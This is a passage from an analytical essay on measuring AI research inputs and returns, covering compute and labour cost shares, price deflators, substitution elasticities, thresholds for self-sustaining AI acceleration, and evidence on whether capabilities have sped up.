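With this input series, the estimated return is always below 1, however productive the research. A true return of 2 becomes 0.67, and a true return of 10 becomes 0.91. Forecasters often ask whether the return exceeds 1, which Epoch AI and others treat as the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. This series can't be used to answer that question.

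Efficiency does belong in effective training compute, which determines how capable the next model will be. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, while the research that raises efficiency uses experimental compute that is not multiplied by efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency should also be counted in AI labour, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI workers, which increases the work that goes into research. The relevant rate is the growth in the efficiency of running models, so Cunningham and colleagues give inference its own efficiency series, separate from training, and multiply it by inference compute. The 3x a year from *The Price of Progress* matches that series more closely than the 3x for pretraining does.

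Even so, tripling AI labour need not triple useful work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

For estimating past returns to research, hours of human work saved remain the better measure of AI labour.

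### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

There is a reasonable case for adjusting experimental compute too. If new methods train a model of a given quality with a third of the compute, a researcher who needs models of that quality can run three times as many experiments on the same chips. On this view, physical compute understates how much research a lab can do.

Whether that is right depends on what researchers need to test. Suppose a laboratory has 10^26 FLOP for experiments, and each experiment uses 1% of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the laboratory can run 1,000 of them. The next year, its experimental compute triples, its largest training run grows fivefold, and algorithmic efficiency triples.

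| What each experiment requires | Experiments the next year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A model as capable as last year's | 9,000 | 9x |
| The same amount of compute as last year | 3,000 | 3x |
| 1% of the largest training run | 600 | 0.6x |

The evidence favours the view that experiments grow with the largest runs. Epoch AI notes that Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale also support this view, since an innovation that saves little compute in a small test may save a great deal in a large run. Laboratories also tend to use efficiency gains to train bigger models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* makes this argument about DeepSeek-V3, which used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models.

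But no published data show how the size of experiments has changed, and Cunningham and colleagues list the question as unresolved. Physical compute is the better default because it falls between the two extremes in the table and requires no assumption about them.

It also captures cheaper experiments, if they exist. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E physical experimental compute, and suppose that experiments really do get cheaper as A rises, so that the research input is A × E. A standard model of discovery is then:

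**growth rate of A ∝ (A × E)^λ ÷ A^b = E^λ ÷ A^(b − λ)**

Here λ measures how strongly more experiments speed up discovery, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The right-hand side contains only physical compute. The model accounts for experiments needing less compute by replacing b with b − λ, which means ideas get harder to find more slowly. In steady growth, which requires b to be larger than λ, the return is λ ÷ (b − λ) if the input is physical compute and λ ÷ b if it is effective compute.

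If λ is 0.5 and b is 1, the return on physical compute is 1 and the return on effective compute is 0.5. Both describe the same laboratory, and both give the right forecast if they are applied to the input they were estimated from. Suppose experimental compute triples each year. With a return of 1 on physical compute, efficiency also triples. Effective compute then grows 9x a year, and a return of 0.5 on that also gives 3x growth in efficiency. Wrongly applying the 0.5 to physical compute would give a forecast of 1.7x a year, and wrongly applying the 1 to effective compute would give 9x.

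## Combining computing power and labour into one measure of research input

A forecaster can't add a laboratory's chip-hours to its researcher headcount because they are in different units. The forecaster can average their growth rates, but the average needs weights, which Cunningham and colleagues take from the laboratory's budget.

### Why cost shares are the weights

Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on staff, and this mix produces the most research possible for the money. Then the last dollar spent on compute added as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one to the other would have produced more research.

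Suppose also that 1% more of both inputs produces 1% more research effort. Buying that much more costs 1% of the budget, 0.6 points of it for compute and 0.4 for staff. Every extra dollar is worth the same, so the compute accounts for 0.6 of the 1% gain. Adding 1% more compute and no more staff therefore raises research effort by 0.6%, which is compute's cost share. In general, using log growth rates:

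**growth in research effort = sum over inputs of (cost share × growth in quantity)**

Spending on each input is price times quantity, so growth in the whole budget is the same weighted sum of quantity growth plus a weighted sum of price growth. Subtracting the prices gives a second version:

**growth in research effort = growth in research spending − sum over inputs of (cost share × growth in price)**

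The second version is more useful to a forecaster who knows spending and prices but not the number of chips or people. Its last term is the deflator for research spending.

Cunningham and colleagues make two assumptions to derive this rule. The first, constant returns to scale, means that doubling every input doubles research effort. This assumption loses no generality, because research effort is an index with no natural unit. If doubling every input produces less than twice as many discoveries, the shortfall appears in the return to research instead.

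The second assumption, that laboratories minimize their costs, can fail. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even when a laboratory chooses badly, its budget still reflects what its managers believe each input is worth, but this holds only if the managers could buy what they wanted. During the 2026 chip shortage, some laboratories wanted to rent more machines at the going price but couldn't. For them, the last chip-hour was worth more than it cost, so compute's share of costs understates the weight it should have in the combined measure.

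Under this rule, the right price index depends on how each laboratory divides its spending between compute and labour, so no off-the-shelf deflator fits AI research. If compute gets 25% cheaper and pay rises 20%, research inputs become about 12% cheaper for a laboratory that spends 65% of its budget on compute, but about 4% more expensive for one that spends 30%.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory uses the same kind of chip in both years, and its budget leaves out final training runs.

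| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | $600 million | $1,680 million | 2.8x |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2.00 | $1.50 | 0.75x |
| Chip-hours | 300 million | 1,120 million | 3.73x |
| Spending on staff | $400 million | $720 million | 1.8x |
| Cost per researcher | $0.80 million | $0.96 million | 1.2x |
| Researchers | 500 | 750 | 1.5x |
| Total spending | $1,000 million | $2,400 million | 2.4x |

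Compute's share of the budget rises from 60% to 70%, so compute averages 65% and staff 35%. Chip-hours grew by 1.32 in logs and the number of researchers by 0.41. Using these average shares as weights gives research effort growth of 0.65 × 1.32 + 0.35 × 0.41 = 1.00 in logs, or about 2.7x.

Deflating spending gives the same answer. Spending grew by ln 2.4 = 0.88 and the price index changed by 0.65 × ln 0.75 + 0.35 × ln 1.2 = −0.12, so research input grew by 0.88 − (−0.12) = 1.00 in log terms.

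| Deflator | Price change | Growth in one year | Growth over three such years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | +20% | 2.0x | 8x |
| Consumer prices | +3% | 2.3x | 13x |
| Index of research inputs | −12% | 2.7x | 20x |
| Price of compute | −25% | 3.2x | 33x |

Pay and the price of compute each misprice the part of the budget that went to the other input. The consumer index gives a figure between the two only by coincidence. (The three-year column repeats the first year's growth and keeps the shares fixed, which is a simplification.)

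### Why the weights have to move

Research effort grows 2.6x with year-one shares (60% and 40%) and 2.8x with year-two shares. The year-two figure is higher because compute grew faster than staff and its share of the budget rose. Averaging the two years works well when shares change by a few percentage points.

National statisticians often value both years' quantities at one year's prices instead. The laboratory's inputs grew 2.84x at year-one prices and 2.58x at year-two prices. The geometric mean of the two is again 2.7x.

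Over longer periods, fixed weights cause much larger errors. Suppose the laboratory's spending on compute keeps growing 2.8x a year and its spending on staff 1.8x, with the same yearly price changes. Compute's share rises to 78%, 85% and 90% in the next three years. Research effort over the four years of growth then comes out as follows:

| Weights | Growth in research effort over four years |
|---|---|
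| First-year shares throughout | 45x |
| Average shares, updated every year | 84x |
| Last-year shares throughout | 134x |

Updating the weights every year is the only one of the three that uses each year's budget for that year's growth.

Averaging two years' shares also fails when an input starts near zero, as AI labour did. In the earlier example of coding agents, a laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on staff and $3 billion on research compute raised the agents' part of that compute from 0.1% to 10%. Total spending and all prices stayed the same, so the second version of the rule gives no growth in research effort. The first version gives 10% growth, because the agents' compute grew 100-fold and the average share puts far too much weight on the early part of that growth. Applying the rule month by month would remove most of the error.

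Zero growth is probably too low as well, since the first agents a laboratory puts to work save much more than they cost. Cost shares don't include that gain, so a forecaster has to add it separately, for example as hours of human work saved.

### Cost shares at real laboratories

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the cost-share method to OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It estimates that compute grew at a log rate of 1.3 a year (3.7x) and staff at 0.85 (2.3x).

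One estimate of compute's share of research spending starts with OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, making compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity and using a broader measure of R&D raised the share to about 75%. With the midpoint of 67% as the weight on compute, and log growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for labour, research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 in log terms, or 3.2x a year.

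The choice of share makes little difference here. A share of 59% gives 3.1x and a share of 75% gives 3.3x, because OpenAI's compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. The share matters a lot only when the inputs grow at very different rates, as they do in the worked example.

A bigger concern is that the 1.3 comes from data on OpenAI's yearly compute spending. If it is a growth rate in dollars, it leaves out the fall in the price of compute. Using Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that the price fell 23% in 2025 would raise compute growth from 1.3 to 1.56 and growth in research effort from 3.2x to 3.8x a year.

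Few other laboratories have published enough to repeat the exercise. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but for Anthropic it could not separate staff from other costs. Chan and colleagues think companies could easily report compute's share of R&D spending, since they already track R&D costs for budgets and taxes. They also warn that the share is hard to interpret, because it can rise when AI replaces researchers but also when training runs get bigger, chip prices change or the company wastes compute.

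### Substitutes and complements

A forecaster can calculate the past shares of spending on compute and labour from the budget, but forecasting future shares requires knowing how easily the two can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ%.

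If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when compute gets cheaper, the laboratory buys so much more of it that compute's share of the budget rises. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute's share falls as it gets cheaper. If σ is 1, the shares don't change with the price of compute.

In the worked example, researchers became 1.6 times as expensive relative to chip-hours (1.2 ÷ 0.75), and chip-hours per researcher rose 2.5x. If prices alone caused that increase, σ is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.6, or about 1.9. But the laboratory might also have bought more chips because its managers became more convinced that large experiments are worthwhile. We can't distinguish between these explanations using one laboratory's budget.

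The value of σ matters most if AI systems start to supply research labour in large quantities while the number of chips stays the same. The next table starts from the laboratory's year-two shares of 70% and 30% and uses the standard formula for a constant elasticity of substitution:

**research effort = (0.7 × compute^ρ + 0.3 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Compute and labour are both measured relative to year two.

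| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 100x labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 2.9x | 17x |
| 1 | 2.0x | 4.0x |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0x | 1.0x |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour (σ) is below 1, adding labour alone can speed up research only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit for the case where the two inputs have equal weight. With σ at about 0.83, unlimited labour could speed up software progress about 32-fold. With σ at about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is about 6-fold.

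### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI laboratories. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" without any new chips, with each generation of AI producing the next one faster.

In their model, an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1, provided that new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if research gets so much easier as algorithms improve that a fixed number of human researchers could also set one off. They consider that unlikely.

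Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) Each observation has a headcount, an average wage, a price of compute and an estimate of research compute. The compute price is the rent for the chips the company was probably using, divided by their speed. If laboratories minimize costs, then:

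**ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)**

The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ. Each company has its own constant, to allow for lasting differences between companies.

With compute priced per calculation, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data). Wages rose much less than the price of compute fell, and laboratories bought far more compute per employee. According to the estimate, if researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a laboratory will use about six times as much compute per person.

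Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can afford, which is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant. The constant reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, it is 1,000. This adds a term to the equation:

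**ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)**

The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

The difference comes from the price of an experiment. Each calculation got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that an experiment of a fixed size relative to them got more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. If laboratories could easily have replaced experiments with people, they would have moved money from compute to staff. Under the second model, the fact that they didn't is evidence that they could not easily do so.

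### How far to trust them

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which laboratories don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assume it is one third of training compute for every company in every year. The ratio comes from the reported split of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

Denain and Wu's figures contradict it, since they imply that R&D compute outside the final training runs cost 3.4 to 9.4 times as much as those runs. Much of what OpenAI listed as training was probably experiments.

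Using the wrong ratio of research compute to final-run compute doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio is constant, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error. But if the true ratio changes, the estimates can be biased. For example, if research compute rose from the same size as the final runs in 2020 to nine times their size in 2024, its annual growth factor would be about 1.7 times the one in the data. That would raise the first estimate of σ, because compute was getting cheaper over the same period. The second estimate could rise or fall.

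The assumption is more damaging to the second estimate, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, yet the laboratories' staff grew many times over. If compute and labour were perfect complements, that hiring would have been pointless because there were no extra experiments for the new staff to work on, so the result conflicts with the data used to estimate it.

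Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, because research compute is simply a third of it. This accounts for much of the model's very close fit (it explains 98% of the variation). With training compute held fixed, σ depends only on whether headcount moved with relative prices, which is weak evidence about how researchers use experiments.

Their robustness checks leave the second estimate near or below zero but move the first one a lot:

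| Version | Compute priced per calculation | Compute priced per frontier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 2.58 implies that computing power and labour are substitutes, while 0.89 implies that they are complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is compatible with either. The standard errors are probably too small, because the data cover only four companies.

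Most of the variation in the data is also a shared trend. Compute got cheaper over the same decade that laboratories came to believe bigger models were better, so a regression on 27 observations will attribute some of the effect of that belief to prices. The estimates are weak evidence about σ, but comparing them shows how much they depend on the unit in which a forecaster prices compute.

### The same laboratory, priced per experiment

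In the worked example, the laboratory's chip-hours grew 3.73x. If its largest training run grew 4x over the same year, and a useful experiment uses a fixed percentage of that run's chip-hours, the laboratory can run 3.73 ÷ 4 = 0.93x as many experiments as before. The price of an experiment triples, because each one needs four times as many chip-hours and each chip-hour costs three quarters as much.

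With the same cost shares, research effort grows by 0.10 in log terms (0.65 × ln 0.93 + 0.35 × ln 1.5), or about 1.1x, instead of 2.7x. If experiments and researchers were perfect complements, effort would fall to 0.93x, and the 250 new researchers would add nothing.

There are also cases in between. If researchers learn over the year to get the same information from tests half as large relative to the biggest run, the price of a test rises 50% instead of 200%.

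| What researchers need from compute | Growth in compute input | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 3.73x | 2.7x |
| Tests whose relative size halves during the year | 1.87x | 1.7x |
| Tests at a fixed percentage of the largest run | 0.93x | 1.1x |

All three rows use the same spending, prices and headcount. The first and last rows differ by more than any two deflators in the earlier table do.

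Pricing per experiment also makes the series depend heavily on a single number, the size of the largest run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If the example laboratory's largest run had shrunk by 20% instead of growing 4x, the number of experiments would have risen 4.7x and research effort 3.1x. One decision about one model is unlikely to change researchers' needs that much. A forecaster who prices per experiment should use the trend in the size of the largest runs rather than the size of the latest run.

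### Which price to use

The case for pricing per experiment rests on evidence that some methods show their value only when tested at large scale. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson treats this as a crux of the debate about rapid self-improvement.

Whitfill and Wu also argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This argument is weaker because the research figures came from the training figures.

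Forethought's main counterargument is that there is little sign that algorithmic progress slowed over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. That number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If the largest runs grow 5x a year and the supply 3x, the number falls 40% a year, and by more than 90% over five years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

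This is a good argument against perfect complements but a weaker one against moderate complements, because the number of researchers was growing quickly and could have made up for some of the lost experiments. Leading laboratories have also taken a growing share of the world's compute, so their own experiments fell by less than the world's.

Laboratories can also get more from each experiment. Forethought lists designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and relying on smaller ones. It also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, as companies reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. It concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is easier to reconcile with the laboratories' behaviour than either 2.58 or zero, since they have kept hiring while spending more and more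 on compute.

Pricing compute per calculation is the better default for measuring past research effort, and pricing it per frontier experiment gives a reasonable lower bound when the largest runs are growing. A forecaster who reports only the per-calculation figure should at least say how fast the largest runs grew over the same period.

Experiments inside laboratories could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing whether methods found in small runs still work in large ones, though few organisations have enough compute to do that at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both staff and compute across teams, or varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper.

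Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the answers were 1.2x, 1.5x and 1.9x. If σ were 1, doubling both would give the product of the first two answers, 1.8x. An answer of 1.9x would mean that each input is worth more when the other grows too, which suggests that they are mild complements. The first two answers can also be used to check the cost shares. They imply that compute accounts for about 69% of the combined effect (ln 1.5 ÷ (ln 1.2 + ln 1.5)), close to the 65% in the worked example.

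## How the choice of deflator changes conclusions about acceleration

People who say that AI is accelerating may mean that research inputs are growing faster than before, that AI systems are improving faster, or that each unit of input yields more improvement. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. If a laboratory's research effort grows 2x one year and 4x the next, while algorithmic efficiency triples in both years, its inputs have accelerated but its progress has not, and its return to research has fallen from 1.6 to 0.8.

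Without a deflator, test scores can show whether AI systems are improving faster. But claims about inputs, or about the yield of each unit of input, require measuring the quantity of inputs, so they depend on a deflator when the data are in dollars. Claims about acceleration are more sensitive to errors in the deflator than claims about growth, because acceleration is a change in the growth rate. A forecaster who is somewhat wrong about prices will still find that AI spending buys much more each year, but may be wrong about whether the growth rate of what it buys rose or fell.

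### Chip sales from 2023 to 2025

The chip-sales table that Epoch AI used to estimate price-performance also gives quarterly spending. These figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Measure | Growth, 2023 to 2024 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real spending | 3.1x | 1.6x |
| Compute bought, if price-performance rises 49% every year | 4.6x | 2.4x |
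| Compute bought, at each year's own price-performance | 3.8x | 3.1x |
| Same, with the GB300 scored at 8 bits | 3.8x | 2.7x |

Spending growth slowed sharply. Applying the 49% trend raises both growth figures, but log growth falls by 0.64 with or without the conversion. Any deflator that changes at a constant rate adds the same amount to log growth every year, so it can't create or remove an acceleration.

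But price-performance rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, when most buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are the right figures for measuring the compute buyers got each year. With them, log growth in compute falls by only 0.20, and about two thirds of the slowdown disappears.

Changing the dates even reverses the result. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, spending grew 2.7x and the compute bought grew 3.2x. Over the next four quarters, spending grew only 1.6x but compute grew 3.4x, so growth in compute purchases sped up slightly while growth in spending slowed. The third quarter of 2024 was the last before Blackwell chips began to ship, which makes it a low base for the second comparison. A claim of acceleration based on these dates would be accurate but would mostly reflect Nvidia's product cycle.

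The slowdown in spending still matters for forecasts. If price-performance had improved only 23% in 2025, compute purchases would have doubled instead of tripling. A forecaster who expects them to keep tripling has to assume either that spending growth will pick up again or that new chips will bring a similar gain in price-performance every year.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

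Cunningham and colleagues use the return to research to ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model this happens if:

**return to research × research effort gained per capability point × capability points gained per unit of log efficiency > 1**

A capability point is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues regress ECI scores on training compute and estimate a gain of about 6.5 points per log unit, so tripling compute adds about 7 points. They assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as an equal increase in compute would.

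Suppose a laboratory permanently raises its research effort by 1%. With a return to research of 1, its algorithmic efficiency ends up 1% higher, which adds 0.065 points to its models' scores. If each point raises research effort by 15.4%, the better models add another 1% of effort, and the cycle repeats without shrinking. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

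Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a 4x gain, and ln 4 ÷ 16 is 0.087, or about 9%. At that rate, an extra 1% of research effort leads to another 0.6%, then 0.3%, with the increases shrinking until they total about 2.3%.

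The return to research of 1 comes from assuming that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow 3x a year. The next table varies one of these growth rates at a time. The lower four rows all use the example laboratory whose budget grew 2.4x in a year, and differ only in the deflator.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per point |
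|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 2.0x (budget deflated by researchers' pay) | 1.6 | 10% |
| 3x | 2.7x (by the index of research inputs) | 1.1 | 14% |
| 3x | 3.2x (by the price of compute) | 0.9 | 16% |
| 3x | 1.1x (compute priced per frontier-scale experiment) | about 11 | 1% |

With the 9% estimate, the conclusion reverses if algorithmic efficiency grows faster than about 7x a year, or if research effort grows more slowly than about 1.9x a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth fall both above and below 7x. Deflating spending by pay gives research effort growth of 2.0x a year, close to the 1.9x threshold.

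The two reversals in the table are weaker than they look, because each changes one number without adjusting a related one. Epoch AI's 10x includes gains from post-training and better data, so it should be paired with a broader measure of research effort that counts spending on both. If that broader measure grew 5x a year, the threshold would be 11%, and 9% would again fall below it.

Pricing compute per frontier-scale experiment also changes the other side of the comparison. A forecaster who thinks large experiments are the scarce input should also expect extra labour, human or artificial, to add little to research. The 9% would then be far too high. A return of 11 is also hard to believe, since it implies that research effort growing 10% a year was enough to triple efficiency.

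### What the calibration assumes

The ratio of growth rates equals the return to research only while algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose the true return is 1, and research effort and efficiency have both been growing 3x a year. The laboratory then starts using AI agents, and growth in research effort jumps to 6x. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so in the first months the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 6, or 0.6, and the apparent threshold rises to 25%, although the true return hasn't changed. Using growth rates from different periods has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues keep growth in research effort at 3x a year, despite OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute running coding agents, partly because their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024.

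Their 9% per point may be too high, both because engineers probably overstated the 4x gain and because people supply only part of the research effort. If labour accounts for 35% of that effort, as in the example laboratory, making researchers four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^0.35, or 1.6, which is about 3% per point. The 1.4–2x gains that technical workers reported to METR would give around 1%.

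On the other hand, the estimate averages over 16 points, and recent points may have brought larger gains. If the whole 4x gain had come during the last eight, the gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also describe a way to estimate the gain from a laboratory's budget, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to AI labour by how much one capability point improves that labour. They put that improvement at 0.15 to 0.30 in log terms. If AI labour were 10% of the budget, the gain would be 1.5–3% per point. Reaching 15% would take a share of at least half, and even a threshold of 7% would take about a quarter to a half. No laboratory publishes its share. The method probably understates the gain while agents are spreading,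 but it is still strong evidence that the threshold was some way off, at least for laboratories that spend mostly on people and experiments.

### Rising rents and forecasts in dollars

Forecasters who extend a trend in dollars also have to predict prices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates OpenAI's past spending on research and development (R&D) compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converts the dollars into FLOP by estimating which chips OpenAI used, their prices and how heavily it used them. For future compute, it converts OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 by assuming that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

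The paper's model turns compute growth into growth in time horizon:

**future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth**

For OpenAI, the two past rates were nearly equal. The forecast date for models completing month-long tasks half the time is 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability on these tasks, the delay is seven years. The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

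The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it cannot produce an acceleration driven only by AI researchers. The paper tests the model's assumption that each doubling of compute lengthens the tasks AI can do by the same proportion. If returns diminish instead, which the paper's data weakly support, AI's ability to do week-long tasks is delayed by seven years rather than two.

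Chip rents rose in 2026, so the price assumption does not hold, at least for that year. Suppose a laboratory's models can complete ten-hour tasks at the start of a year in which its compute spending grows 1.6x, as OpenAI's R&D compute spending did between 2024 and 2025.

| Price of a calculation | Growth in compute | Time horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 29% (40% more compute per dollar) | 2.2x | 22 hours |
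| Unchanged | 1.6x | 16 hours |
| Rises 35% | 1.2x | 12 hours |

In the last case, the laboratory ends the year with 1.9 times less compute than the forecaster expected. Reaching the expected level takes a little over six months if compute keeps growing at the past rate of about 3.3x a year, but 19 months if it grows only 1.5x a year, as it might late in the decade.

These delays last only if prices stay high. Once new capacity brings rents back to their old trend, the same dollars buy the compute the forecaster originally projected. The research missed in the meantime is partly made up later, because progress in the model is easier when fewer ideas have been found. A rent increase that lasts a year should therefore change a forecast for 2027 more than a forecast for 2033. Laboratories with long contracts or their own chips would lose less than the table suggests.

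The shortage may also coincide with faster spending growth, since demand for AI causes the shortage and also raises the revenue that pays for compute. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026.

If compute spending grew as fast as revenue, though, deflating it would show no acceleration between 2025 and 2026. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of compute fell 23% in 2025, so 4.7x growth in spending becomes 6.1x growth in compute (4.7 ÷ 0.77). With a 35% price increase in 2026, 8x growth in spending becomes 5.9x growth in compute (8 ÷ 1.35).

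Part of the acceleration in revenue also comes from adding companies together. According to Todd, OpenAI has grown 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5x a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10x. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it accounts for most of the total.

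### Have capabilities sped up?

Tests give fairly strong evidence that progress in AI capabilities sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers) to work through a problem before answering.

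Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date, to earlier data on four measures of capability. The researchers then checked how well each curve predicted later models. For the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

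The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained for. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not detect a real acceleration. The evidence supports faster progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but leaves open whether progress in other abilities sped up.

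In November 2026 METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different choices of analysis, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4.

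Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit missing from headlines about Anthropic developing AI twice as quickly.

### Does input growth account for it?

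Growth in compute does not explain the 2024 speed-up. Deflated by each year's own prices, chip purchases grew 3.8x in 2024 and 3.1x in 2025, and even the most favourable choice of dates gives only a slight acceleration. OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew 1.6x in 2025, which would mean about 2.3x growth in compute if the prices it paid followed Epoch AI's trend. The size of final training runs does not explain the speed-up either. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest training run at the time, but Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 137, below the 142 of o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and scored 150.

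Each unit of compute must therefore have yielded more, at least on these tests. Part of the gain may be temporary. Laboratories can speed up progress by moving compute into reinforcement learning, but only until it takes up a large part of their budgets. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

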